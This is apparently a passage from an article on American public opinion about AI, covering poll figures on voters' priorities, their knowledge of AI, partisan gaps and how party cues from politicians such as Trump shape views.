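Few voters put AI near the top of their concerns. The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, while far more thought it likely to cause human extinction. These answers are hard to reconcile if taken literally, since people who think AI will probably kill everyone should consider it the most important issue. They may think the danger is distant or that politicians can do nothing about it, or they may have given the pollster an answer they don't act on. In a discussion of the results, Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political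 data, recalled that the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, hurt Republicans far more than earlier polling had suggested. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would matter to voters in the same way only after a crisis.

Much of the agreement between the parties also rests on little knowledge of AI. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Daily users scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 53% of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, explained the fear of runaway machines to the Associated Press by recalling *Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", but he was more worried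 about self-driving trucks.

Theusch can have a legitimate opinion about his job without knowing how engineers train a model. But opinions formed without much information can change quickly. Annenberg measured how stable opinions were by comparing the same people's answers four months apart. Their views of AI's future effect on the country scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean the first answer was no guide to the second. Most people were fairly consistent, but a good number had shifted.

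Comparisons between polls also depend on how each one divides people. YouGov's figures on the end of humanity compare liberals with conservatives. Pew and Annenberg compare Democrats with Republicans, counting independents with the party they lean towards, while Politico compared people by their 2024 vote. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so liberals are a smaller and more left-wing group, and a gap between ideologies will often be wider than a gap between parties. The fall from YouGov's 17 points to Politico's 10 therefore does not show that Americans' views converged in mid-September. Changes in how people describe themselves can also affect the results. If some worried moderates started to call themselves liberals after 2023, the liberal figure would rise without anyone becoming more afraid.

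### Whether voters follow their leaders

None of these polls can show that people adopted a view of AI because their party held it. An experiment can test this by telling a randomly chosen group of participants where a politician stands and comparing their answers with those of the other participants. Political scientists call this information a party cue.

The most relevant experiment concerned Trump but not AI. Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions on some issues, such as the minimum wage. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was Trump's. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump and those who called themselves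 conservative.

Such cues seem likely to work well on AI, since few people know much about it or have a long-standing opinion to defend. But unlike the minimum wage, AI is something people use themselves and hear about from employers and children. Because politicians are not their only source of information, the cues might have less effect.

Annenberg's winter survey suggests that naming politicians in a question about AI widens the partisan gap. Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. They differed by 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating it, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying yes. The two questions also differ in substance, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of naming politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic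 about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that the 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, said that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

Republicans had received a prominent cue by mid-September, but many were still unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy. When *Trump and AI* asked what he cared about most, 42% answered innovation, 28% safety, and 30% did not know. Trump's own position was unclear. Within two months of calling guardrails unnecessary, he said he did not mind them, so Republicans who wanted to agree with him would have had to change their position too.
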